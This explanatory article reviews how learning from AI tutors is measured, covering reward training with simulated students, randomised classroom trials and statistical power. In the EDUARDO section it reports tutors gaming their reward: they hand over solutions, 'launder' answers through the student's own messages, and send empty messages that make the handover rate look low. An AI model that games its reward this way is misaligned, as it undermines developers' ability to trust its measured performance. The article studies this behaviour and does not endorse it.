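| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 90% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 11% |
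| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5% |
| Trained only on the judges' verdicts | 7.6 | 3% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 1% |

Training without a penalty for giving the solution tripled the improvement in the simulated student's results, but the tutor nearly always gave the solution. A moderate penalty removed most of that behaviour and kept most of the improvement.

LearnLM scored highest for teaching quality among the tutors in the study, yet the simulated student improved little after talking to it. Its teaching may be less effective than that score suggests. But a retest on the same problem favours tutors that say more about the answer, so the retest may also underrate a tutor that says little.

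The penalty also depends on what the judges count as giving the solution. When Macina and colleagues later tested the published TutorRL model, their judge found that it gave the solution in 83% of conversations. Their standard was probably stricter, because the untrained model's rate was 93% in their test and 29% in the original one.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

In October 2026 Macina and colleagues introduced EDUARDO, a training method meant to reduce the reward a tutor gets for telling a simulated student the answer. The method tests the student on a changed version of the problem, with the tutor's messages hidden, and adds two pass-or-fail conditions.

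The changed problem has the same structure as the original but different numbers or a different story. In one pair, the tutor helps with finding *m*² − 2*m* + 1, where *m* is a root of *x*² − 2*x* − 7 = 0. The answer is 8, because *m*² − 2*m* equals 7. The test then asks for *r*² − 5*r* + 10, where *r* is a root of *x*² − 5*x* − 4 = 0. The answer is 14, so remembering 8 doesn't help. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 8,671 such pairs and check each new problem by solving it without seeing the intended answer.

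During the test, the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote, but the simulated student can still read its own messages. The tutor can therefore earn a reward only by getting the student to write down something that helps it on the test.

The researchers measure success with the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the simulated student achieved:

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

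Here *p* is the share of correct answers in 16 attempts at the changed problem. A rise from 20% to 60% and a rise from 80% to 90% both count as 0.5, because each removes half of the errors. If results get worse, Δ is the difference between the two shares.

A model judge then checks that everything the tutor said was correct and that the tutor did not give the student the solution. If either check fails, the reward is −0.2 regardless of the gain. Otherwise the reward is the gain, reduced if the tutor wrote or reasoned at length.

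In the example with the roots, the simulated student solves the changed problem in 6 of 16 attempts before the conversation, or 37.5%. If it solves 11 of 16 afterwards, or 68.75%, the gain is 0.3125/0.625 = 0.5, so a tutor that passes both checks and keeps its messages short gets a reward of 0.5. If all its messages were 225 tokens long, 50% over the limit of 150, the reward would fall by 20% to 0.4. If it had given away the solution, the reward would be −0.2 for the same improvement.

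The definition of handover is strict. The tutor fails if it names the key method, even in a question, before the student has tried anything. The earlier hint for 3(*x* − 4) = 2*x* + 5 asks what the equation looks like once you multiply out the bracket, so it would probably fail as the tutor's first message. But the tutor may demonstrate an idea on a different example if the student is stuck.

### Did the new test stop the tutor from telling?

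The researchers trained a small model with the full method, then again with one part removed at a time. The last column shows how often the tutor's reply beat a human teacher's, according to the MathTutorBench reward model described earlier.

| Version of the training | Simulated gain | Handed over the solution | Beat the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
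| Tested on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's messages left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the two conditions, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations and achieved almost the same gain. Hiding the tutor's messages didn't prevent this, because a simulated student can restate a method it was told, and the student's own messages stay visible during the test. During development, some tutors gave the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which the researchers call "answer-echo laundering".

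The 13% in the last row is misleading because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages to the simulated student were empty, and an empty message can't reveal anything. The tutor had used up its word limit on private reasoning. The researchers trained each version only once and at one size, so small differences between the rows may be due to chance.

Macina's team concludes that training won't remove a behaviour the tutor isn't penalised for. The result also means the simulated test gave no reason to prefer guiding a student to telling them the answer. That preference came from the ban on handover, which is a judgement about good teaching, much like the pedagogical-quality ratings described earlier. If people learn less from being told than from being guided, the test missed the difference. But telling may work just as well in some cases, and there the ban would make the tutor worse.

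The test does not distinguish well between tutors. All the competent tutors in the study had gains between 0.19 and 0.29, and two that gave away the solution in over 80% of conversations still had gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Much of the gain seems to come from the simulated student's own attempts, whatever the tutor says.

Training changed how the largest model taught. Requests to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22% of its messages and guiding questions from 23% to 41%, while explanations fell from 19% to 4%. In one conversation, the untrained model explained why a sequence that adds 2 each time is arithmetic and one that doubles is not, whereas the trained model asked the student for the key difference between the two sequences.

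The researchers present the tutor's requests for justification as something it discovered, since the reward doesn't include them. But the tutor's instructions during training said that students remember best what they put into their own words, which gave it some encouragement to make such requests.

The same training reduced the share of messages in which the model asked for independent work to zero. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help, for example by solving one problem with the student, giving a few prompts on the next, and leaving the third to the student. Each training conversation covered only one problem, so it ended before any benefit from working alone could appear. A tutor trained this way might ask excellent questions but leave the student dependent on them. Training on a series of problems could reward withdrawing help, but each conversation would take longer to simulate.

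The trained model needs less prompting than the original model to avoid giving too much help. With a plain prompt, it scored 0.76 out of 1 on this in simulated lessons, up from 0.52 before training and about level with the best commercial model tested. This could benefit students who use a chatbot without any teaching instructions. When the prompt stated the grading criteria, though, the leading commercial models did better than the trained one.

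### Do simulated students learn as people do?

Adak's team reviewed 88 tutoring studies, 14 of which used simulated students. The results of those 14 studies apply to people only if the simulated students respond to teaching as people do. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, January 2026) tested part of this assumption with about 1,900 real conversations from Eedi, an online learning platform. In each one, a human tutor helped a middle-school student with a mathematics question.

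The researchers gave a model the conversation up to a certain point, had it write the student's next message, and compared that with what the student had written. The table shows how often the two messages had the same purpose, such as answering or asking a question, and how often they were both right or both wrong. The last column shows how often the model made the same mistake as the real student when the student was wrong.

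| Simulated student | Same kind of message | Both right or both wrong | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini with time to reason | 58% | 59% | 1% |
| Small Llama model trained on real students' messages | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| The same model, trained further to be realistic | 68% | 58% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of what the student went on to do | 51% | 68% | 19% |

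The prompted models mostly gave correct answers, which raised their scores in the middle column because real students were usually right too. They almost never made the same mistake as the student. Even with a summary of the student's behaviour, GPT-4.1 reproduced fewer than one in five mistakes. Human evaluators who checked a sample found the same pattern.

Tutoring is largely about noticing and explaining students' mistakes. If simulated students rarely turn 3(*x* − 4) into 3*x* − 4, a tutor trained on them gets little practice at noticing that mistake and little reward for explaining it well.

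The prompted models also wrote longer messages than real students, who averaged about four words per message. GPT-4.1 averaged about eleven, even after seeing an example of a real conversation. When one tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the student wrote "yes", while GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." A tutor trained on conversations with these models could come to rely on explanations that real students don't volunteer.

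No model could predict every message exactly, since the same student might reply differently on another day. A simulated student could also be useful without sounding like a child, if the tutoring that helps it most also helps people most. To test that, researchers would have to try the same tutors on simulated and real students and check whether the tutors rank in the same order. Scarlatos and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared single messages. They did estimate how each message would change a knowledge-tracing model's assessment of the student. The models trained on real messages came closer to the real students on this measure, but it reflects how much a student seems to know, not how much they go on to learn.

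The study adapted its plain prompt from TutorRL's, so its results are a warning about TutorRL's method in particular. They apply less directly to EDUARDO, whose simulated student wasn't told to act confused. That student is a small Llama model that makes real mistakes as it tries to solve each problem, though they may not be the mistakes that children make. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that such a model lacks a learner's working memory, feelings and typical misconceptions.

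A simulated student also doesn't forget. Training the tutor doesn't change the student, so the student brings to the test only what it wrote during the conversation, all of which it can reread. Rereading worked better than self-testing for Roediger and Karpicke's students after five minutes but worse after two days. A simulated student tested right after the lesson can show only immediate benefits, so training a tutor on its results doesn't reward methods whose benefits appear later.

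Macina's team also used the MathTutorBench reward model to compare its tutors' replies with the human tutor's in existing conversations with real Eedi students. Training raised the share of replies that scored higher than the human tutor's from 39% to 72% for the smallest model. For the largest, the share fell from 84% to 82%. The students never saw the new replies, so the check can't show whether they would have learned more.

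### Results from real students

The most faithful signal is how well real students do later, without help. If a developer assigned two versions of a tutor at random, the reward for version A could be

$$r_A = \text{average unaided score with A} - \text{average unaided score with B}$$

Giving away answers wouldn't raise this reward unless it also helped students on the test. A tutor could still prepare students narrowly for the test, as the teachers at the Air Force Academy may have done, so the test would have to include later work or unfamiliar problems.

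Among studies of AI tutoring, the high-school trial of adaptive practice mentioned earlier comes closest to this. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) ran a five-month Python course at ten schools in Taipei. All students watched the same lectures and could get help from the same GPT-4o tutor, which was instructed not to give direct answers. The researchers randomly assigned each student either to a fixed series of practice problems, ordered from easy to hard, or to an algorithm that chose the difficulty of the next problem.

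The algorithm needed to estimate what each student knew, but classic knowledge tracing didn't suit the course. Students had to keep trying until they solved each problem, so they all eventually succeeded, but typing errors meant they rarely did so on the first try. Marking each problem right or wrong would therefore have shown almost nothing about what they knew. Chung's team instead had a language model count each student's serious attempts, leaving out resubmissions that only changed the formatting or fixed a typo.

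The algorithm treats mastery as a matter of degree. It assumes that the number of serious attempts a student needs, *E*, falls with practice towards a personal minimum *c*:

$$E_{\text{new}} = c + (E - c)\,e^{-\tau(1.2 + a)}$$

Here τ is the student's learning speed, and *a* is the difficulty of the problem just solved, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). Under this formula, students learn more from harder problems.

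The algorithm can't observe these quantities directly, so it keeps a list of possible students with different values and updates how likely each one is. Suppose two possible students are equally likely, one expected to need one serious attempt at the next problem and the other expected to need three. If the real student needs three, the probability of the second rises from 50% to about 79%.

The algorithm then plans ahead to keep the difficulty suited to the student. The reward is 1 for a problem at the ideal level and drops by 0.25 for each level above or below that. The ideal level depends on how much of the initial gap between *E* and *c* remains. It is easy while more than 60% is left, medium down to 40%, hard down to 20%, and very hard after that.

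Suppose a student starts at four attempts and has a minimum of one. With a learning speed of 0.3, the gap falls to 70% after one easy problem and to 49% after two, so the third problem should be medium. With a speed of 0.1, the student would need five easy problems before moving up.

The planner's reward therefore came from estimated mastery and a rule about suitable difficulty. The researchers had set both with the help of a small pilot study. They used exam scores only to check afterwards whether the method had worked.

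The programme enrolled 1,047 students, and the researchers analysed 770 after excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or took a version of the course that wasn't comparable. On a written exam taken without devices, students given the adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher than those given the fixed series. The 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

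Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive series spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra engagement accounts for nearly all the benefit. That estimate is less certain than the main result because the researchers didn't randomly assign how hard students worked.

The trial optimised only the order of the problems, not the wording of the tutor's answers, so it doesn't show that training on learning results can produce better explanations. The same estimate of mastery would also be risky as a reward for a tutor's answers, because a tutor that gave away the solution would reduce the number of attempts a student needed, and the algorithm would count that as a sign of mastery.

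Using the exam itself as the reward would avoid this problem, but a single score can't show which practice problems or tutor answers helped. A student in the course solved about 150 problems, asked the tutor for help along the way, and took one exam at the end. Training would also have to wait five months for the score. Even detecting a difference between two versions of the course required hundreds of students.

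Exam results can still help a developer choose between a few ways of teaching. Chung's team also randomly varied the tutor's instructions, with a different teaching emphasis in each version. They found no significant differences in exam scores or engagement between the versions. In every version, the tutor was told to keep its replies short and not to give direct answers, so the trial didn't compare hints with full solutions.

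## How hard is it to measure what an answer taught?

A developer can show two answers to a few hundred raters and know within a day which one they prefer. Finding out which one taught more takes two groups of learners, because someone who has already learned the material from one answer can't show how well the other teaches it. Each group studies one answer and takes a test, and the difference between the groups has to be detectable despite the much larger differences between individual learners.

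### How many learners does a trial need?

Researchers usually plan a trial for 80% power. This means that if the effect is real and as large as they expect, four trials in five will find a difference that is significant at the 5% level. The number of learners in each of two equal groups is then

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. A difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 is the margin that lets 80% of trials get there.

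| Effect | Learners in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 392 |
| 0.15 SD | 697 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,272 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many learners. The adaptive practice in the Taipei trial raised exam scores by 0.15 SD over five months. Two explanations of the same algebra problem probably differ by less than that in their effect on scores, unless the test covers only that kind of problem.

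Preferences are cheaper to measure because each rater sees both answers. If 60% of raters prefer the full solution, the number of comparisons needed to tell this from an even split is

$$\left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

At a dollar each, these comparisons cost about $200. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD on learning requires 784 people in total, all of whom have to study the material and take a test.

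Many trials are much smaller. In one described by UMass Amherst, the economist Christian Rojas and colleagues encouraged 29 students in one section of an economics course to use AI with guidance and barred 28 students in another section from using it. The AI section became more engaged and confident, but its exam scores were no different. A trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.74 SD or more and would probably have missed a gain or loss of 0.3 SD, so the result doesn't establish a gap between perceived and actual learning. With one section per method, the trial also can't separate the effect of AI from any other difference between the two classes.

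### Randomising whole classes

Researchers often assign whole classes to a method, because a teacher can't easily teach half a class differently. Students in the same class have the same teacher and often similar backgrounds, so their scores resemble each other and each extra student adds less information. The number of learners needed grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of students in a class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of 25 and ρ = 0.15, the factor is 4.6. A trial looking for an effect of 0.2 SD then needs about 1,800 students in each group instead of 392, or about 145 classes in total.

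A trial planned for 2027–28 shows how many students it can take to measure learning. *AI Tutoring After Mistakes* (Oreopoulos, 2026) registers a study of about 2,000 students at some 20 middle schools in Tennessee. In simulations based on an earlier trial, randomising individual students gave at least 80% power to detect the target effect, while randomising the same students by class gave less than 65%.

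Randomising students individually requires software that can show classmates different explanations. It also means that a student who gets a good explanation may pass it on to a classmate in the other group, which makes the two explanations seem closer in effectiveness than they are.

### What should the test cover?

Researchers often write their own tests. They know what the students practised and can ask about exactly that, which makes the effect larger and easier to detect.

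Suppose a tutor raises the share of linear equations that students solve from 50% to 60%. On a test of only linear equations, where scores have an SD of 25 points, the gain is 0.4 SD, and 98 students per group are enough to detect it. On a national test where one question in 20 is a linear equation, the same improvement raises the average score by only half a point. If the SD of that test is 15 points, the gain is 0.033 SD, and detecting it takes about 14,000 students per group.

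A narrow test can also overstate learning. If its questions closely resemble the tutor's examples, students may do well by remembering the examples. Researchers can guard against this by testing transfer, for example by asking students who practised bare equations to compare two phone plans. But they then have to decide how different the new problem should be, and a student may fail the phone question because of difficulty with the reading rather than the algebra.

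Converting SDs into months of schooling doesn't make tests comparable either. The nonprofit Accelerate equated a difference of 0.11 SD on an Arizona mathematics test with about three extra months of learning, as Barshay reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026). At that rate, the 0.15 SD from Taipei would equal about four months. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* gives the Taipei result as six to nine months, "by some estimates".

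### Waiting and losing people

An immediate test can favour the wrong method, as it did when Roediger and Karpicke's students did better after rereading than after self-testing. A later test delays the results, and some learners don't come back for it.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), 6,997 middle-school students practised mathematics online in one lesson, and 90% of them took a test that their teachers gave in class about a week later. A developer who emailed a quiz to chatbot users would probably get responses from a much smaller share.

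Dropout distorts a comparison most when it differs between the groups. Suppose 100 students learn from hints, 100 learn from full solutions, and half of each group could pass a test a week later. The hints discourage 20 of the weakest students, who never take the test. The hint group's pass rate is then 50 out of 80, or 63%, against 50% for the other group. The hints seem to teach more because students who would have failed dropped out. Researchers can check whether one group loses more students than the other, but they can't know how the missing students would have scored.

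### One answer among hundreds

Suppose a tutor gives each student 300 answers during a course, and together the answers raise exam scores by 0.15 SD. If each answer contributes equally, one answer raises scores by 0.0005 SD. A trial would need about 63 million students in each group to detect an effect that small.

Developers can reduce the number by testing students on the specific point each answer explains. An explanation of how to multiply out a bracket may noticeably change how many students can do it next week, even if it hardly changes their exam results. But such a narrow test misses wider effects. A tutor that makes students check their own work might raise their exam scores a lot while barely improving their results on any one question.

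Answers can also depend on each other. Adding up their separate effects may therefore not give the effect of the whole conversation.

### When the test becomes the target

A test good enough to compare two tutors may not be good enough to train one. If the test always uses equations of the form 3(*x* − 4) = 2*x* + 5, training may produce a tutor that drills this form and neglects to teach what an equation means. If the score covers only students who take the test, training may also reward a tutor for discouraging weak students from taking it.

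Chance can mislead a developer even when nothing exploits the test. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of an explanation on 100 learners each. Each group's average has a standard error of 0.1 SD, so the highest of the 20 averages is expected to lie about 0.19 SD above the mean. The developer would pick a "winner" that teaches no more than the others, and would have to test it again on new learners to find this out.

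Developers can make a test harder to exploit by drawing new questions from a large bank, adding unfamiliar kinds of problems, and counting students who leave. They can also keep a separate test that is never used in training. If the tutor's results rise on the training test but not on the separate one, the tutor has probably learned little beyond how to prepare students for the training test.

### What have researchers measured so far?

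Because learning is hard to measure, few studies of AI tutors measure it. In their October 2026 review, Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies by the strongest evidence each provides about learners.

| Strongest evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| A component works or a response looks right | 12 |
| The teaching is of good quality, according to a rubric or judge | 49 |
| Students behave differently or do better on a task | 17 |
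| People learned | 9 |
| People remembered after a delay, or solved new kinds of problem | 1 |

Seventy-six studies reached at least the level of teaching quality, ten measured human learning, and one measured transfer or delayed retention. The reviewers stress that these are not failure rates, since a study that builds a simulated student, for example, need not claim that anyone learned. But only ten of the 34 studies that report some result for learners or their tasks measured learning.

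The ranking describes what a study could show, not how well the researchers carried it out, so a careful study of teaching quality may be more reliable than a poor trial with students. The reviewers conclude that AI tutors can teach under some conditions. They also cite Ruffle&Riley, a tutor that engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning. Most of the studies they found concern mathematics, programming and other subjects where answers are easy to mark, so even less is known about history or writing.

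### Access is not use

The larger trials mostly give one group access to a tutor and compare it with a group without access. If a share *u* of the students with access use the tutor and each gains *d*, the group's average gain is *u* × *d*. For example, if the tutor raises users' scores by 0.2 SD but only 15% of students use it, the average gain is 0.03 SD. Detecting a gain that small takes about 17,400 students per group, 44 times as many as if everyone used the tutor.

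Low use is common. Barshay describes a rule of thumb in education technology that only about 5% of students use a tool as much as its makers recommend. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a school district where younger students working alone averaged a little over five minutes a week on an AI tutoring platform, while those who worked with a human tutor averaged almost ten. The two groups' reading scores didn't differ meaningfully, as one would expect with so little time on the platform.

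Comparing users with non-users avoids the dilution, but the students who logged on to that platform were more likely to be doing well already. The Arizona figure of 0.11 SD has the same weakness. It comes from a study of about 6,000 students with access to a practice website called Goblins. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored higher than similar students who used it less, but that may be because they were more interested in mathematics.

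Three randomised trials reported in 2026 seem to give conflicting answers about AI tutors.

| | University of Maryland | Khan Academy in Tennessee | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | GPT-4o with course materials | Khanmigo, set to coach | Google's Gemini tutor |
| Use | Optional | In daily remedial lessons | Led by teachers for eight weeks |
| Outcome | Final course grades | Mathematics scores | Mathematics scores |
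| Effect | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course, −0.29 SD in all courses | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | +0.26 SD |

### Lower grades at Maryland

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. They grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which ones would add an AI study assistant to their course websites. Where instructors taught the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Across all courses the difference was 0.29 SD, which is significant only at the 10% level. The abstract of the working-paper version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 SD figure.

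Students with access to the assistant also took part less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes (−0.90 SD). About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. This pattern would fit students using the assistant in place of the work they learn from.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) objects that, by the researchers' own figures, only about 15% of the students with access ever tried the study's AI assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most instructors left the assistant in a mode that answers questions directly. Only two ended the term with the mode that guides students towards an answer, so Bartanen doubts that the study tested tutoring at all.

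The size of the effect is hard to explain if so few students used the assistant. If the whole loss came from using it, an average loss of 0.29 SD would mean a loss of about 1.9 SD per user, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Bartanen thinks this implausibility alone is reason enough to dismiss the result.

Access could have affected students who never opened the assistant, for example if their instructors changed how they taught or if an official chatbot made students feel freer to use other ones. But the trial could also have produced a large difference by chance. It had 2,379 students, about 79 per instructor. If 10% of the variation in grades lies between instructors, the formula for trials that randomise whole classes gives them about the same precision as 270 students randomised individually. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of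 about 0.34 SD or more. Comparing sections of the same course makes the estimate more precise but leaves fewer instructors.

Grades also depend on who gives them. When instructors mark their own students, a few strict markers in one group can make the tutor look harmful. Instructors also decide how many quizzes and discussions to put online, which affects measured participation.

The trial is therefore weak evidence that the assistant's answers taught students badly. It also gives a university little reason to expect better grades from adding a chatbot to its course websites. Training a model on these grades would be a mistake, because most of the students who received them never read any of the assistant's answers.

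### A tutor that students seldom asked

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly assigned students used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial mathematics lessons, and 96% of them tried the tutor at least once.

Students didn't use the tutor much after that. Chalkbeat quotes the researchers as saying that "access was nearly universal but engagement was thin". The median student messaged the tutor on a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat also reports that many students sent off-topic messages or tried to talk the tutor into giving them the answer.

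The students gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would give 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Khan, says he wants to "anchor on" the 0.14 figure. Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the study. Scaling up the gain this way is reasonable if the programme helps students only by getting them to take part, but the larger figure applies to students who participate all year, and many did not.

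Neither figure measures the effect of Khanmigo, the AI tutor, alone, since students also got Khan Academy's exercises and videos. The gains resemble those that other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI. The tutor may have added nothing, or a small gain that the trial couldn't separate from the effect of the exercises and videos. A developer who used these scores to reward Khanmigo's answers would mostly be rewarding them for gains that came from the exercises.

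### Teaching around the tutor

The gain in Sierra Leone was more than three times as large, at 0.26 SD after eight weeks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) equates this to more than a year of typical progress, with stronger students gaining most. Teachers led the use of the tutor, so students didn't have to decide to ask it for help. Unless a comparison group had the same sessions without AI, the gain includes the effects of the teachers and the extra structure as well as the tutor's answers.

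An experiment with Khan Academy in India suggests how much that structure can matter. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) conclude that the limit on such software is whether schools organise its use so that students keep working productively, rather than its technology or content.

The three trials in the table can therefore all be right. They tested different tutors on students of different ages, and compared the tutors with different kinds of teaching. Nobody can use these effects to rank the tutors, much less tell which style of answer teaches best. A trial comparing answer styles needs to give both groups the same lessons, exercises and time, and vary only the answers.

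### Success in practice and a test a week later

The trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues comes close to this. They built a mathematics practice website called NUMI, and about 100 teachers in Tennessee used it for one lesson in March 2026. All students had the same videos and exercises. After a mistake, half saw a worked solution, while an AI tutor led the other half through the problem step by step without directly giving the answer. In terms of the algebra example, the trial compares full solutions with guidance, although the AI group could also ask for a hint before starting a problem.

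The researchers independently varied a second feature. Half the students had to get three answers in a row right before they could move on, while the rest could move on when they liked. Many learning apps would count three correct answers in a row as mastery. Among students without AI, the rule raised the share who achieved this in the first exercise from 30% to 58%.

The test a week later had four questions, two on the topic a student had practised and two on a topic that only other students had practised. Without AI or the rule, students got 39% of the practised questions right and 34% of the others, so one lesson of practice had a small lasting effect. The rule had no detectable further effect (an estimated −0.01 questions out of two, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.06). But practice raised scores by only 0.11 questions, so the rule might still have increased that benefit by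 half.

Luck could explain part of the difference between the streaks and the test. A student who gets each question right half the time has a 25% chance of three in a row within five questions and a 51% chance within ten. In the trial, students without AI answered about five questions when the rule didn't apply and ten when it did. More attempts can therefore produce many more streaks without any learning. Some students may also have understood the material on the day and forgotten it within a week, and the researchers can't tell these explanations apart.

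Among students who had to get three answers right in a row, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on their next attempt after a mistake. They also took nearly three minutes longer to get back to a right answer and got through fewer questions. This comparison isn't fully random, because the tutor also affected which students made mistakes.

A week later, 40.2% of these students answered the practised question from the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% of those who had seen worked solutions (p = 0.065). On the matching question from the unpractised topic, the two groups did almost equally well. Students who could move on freely did no better with the tutor. The researchers suggest that students who can't skip ahead have more reason to use the help, but the 40.2% versus 37.0% result is one of several comparisons and could be due to chance.

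About 3,200 students took the trial's very short test after practising under the three-in-a-row rule. Even with that many students, a single question can reliably detect only a difference of at least about five percentage points. If guidance really beats worked solutions by three points, most trials of this size would fail to confirm it.

### What could make it cheaper?

Learning platforms can randomise explanations with almost no extra work. NUMI randomly assigned each student at login, and teachers didn't know in advance who would get what. It varied the tutor, the rule and the topic at the same time, so the same students helped answer several research questions.

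A platform could take this much further by testing many topics on the same students. Suppose it has two explanations for each of 50 topics and picks one at random for each student and topic. With 2,000 students, each explanation gets about 1,000 readers, enough to detect a difference of about 0.13 SD on a quiz about that topic. Using a separate group of students for each topic would take 100,000 students. Sharing students across topics works if they read the explanations and if an explanation of one topic has little effect on quiz scores for another.

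Training can also average over many uncertain results, so developers don't need to be sure about every pair of answers. Suppose one answer teaches 0.2 SD more than another. With 50 learners on each answer, the better one gets the higher average score about 84% of the time. With one learner on each, it scores higher about 56% of the time. Unlike a bias towards fluency, these errors even out over many pairs. If the real difference is only 0.05 SD, though, the better answer scores higher only about 60% of the time, even with 50 learners on each.

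Short delayed quizzes can do more than they did in the NUMI trial if students take several. In Oreopoulos's plan for the next one, each student answers about 24 questions, three to five school weeks after practising. Averaging over *k* questions reduces the variation between students' scores to

$$0.483^2\left(0.4 + \frac{0.6}{k}\right)$$

Here 0.483 is the SD of one question marked right or wrong, and 0.4 is the correlation between a student's results on two questions. Both values come from the NUMI trial. The 0.6 part averages out over more questions, but the 0.4 part remains however long the quiz is, because some students are stronger than others. Researchers can remove some of the 0.4 part by adjusting for students' earlier work. The table shows how many students per group are needed to detect a gain of 3.2 percentage points, the effect sought in the new trial.

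| Delayed test | Students in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 question | 3,570 |
| 4 questions | 1,960 |
| 24 questions | 1,520 |
| 24 questions, with earlier work explaining 40% of the lasting differences between students | 950 |

Lengthening a quiz from one question to four reduces the number of students needed by more than lengthening it from four to 24, so a platform could learn a lot from quizzes that take a few minutes. Platforms already record students' earlier work, so using it takes no extra student time.

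The planned trial also makes a cleaner comparison. All students will practise the same material under the same rule, and the only difference will be whether a mistake leads to a conversation with the tutor or to a worked solution. Students won't be able to ask for a hint beforehand.

Developers could avoid much of the waiting if they found an early measure that predicts later results. Such a measure is useful for training only if changes in teaching that improve it also improve later results. The usual check doesn't test this, because it looks only at whether students who score well on the early measure also score well later. For example, students who get three answers in a row right probably know more, on average, than those who don't, yet the NUMI rule produced many more of these streaks and no detectable gain a week later.

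To check that, researchers need a set of experiments that each record both measures. Each experiment supplies one data point, as each section did in the research on course evaluations, so ten experiments could reveal only a strong correlation between early and late effects. Errors in estimating those effects would make the correlation look weaker than it is. Oreopoulos plans to record how students recover from mistakes, along with their scores on the delayed quizzes and the district's mathematics test. That would show whether the three measures move together for one change in teaching.

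A platform that ran dozens of small experiments a year could build such a collection much faster. But it would have to keep giving some students delayed tests after training began, because a model trained to raise an early measure may do so in ways that the earlier experiments didn't cover.
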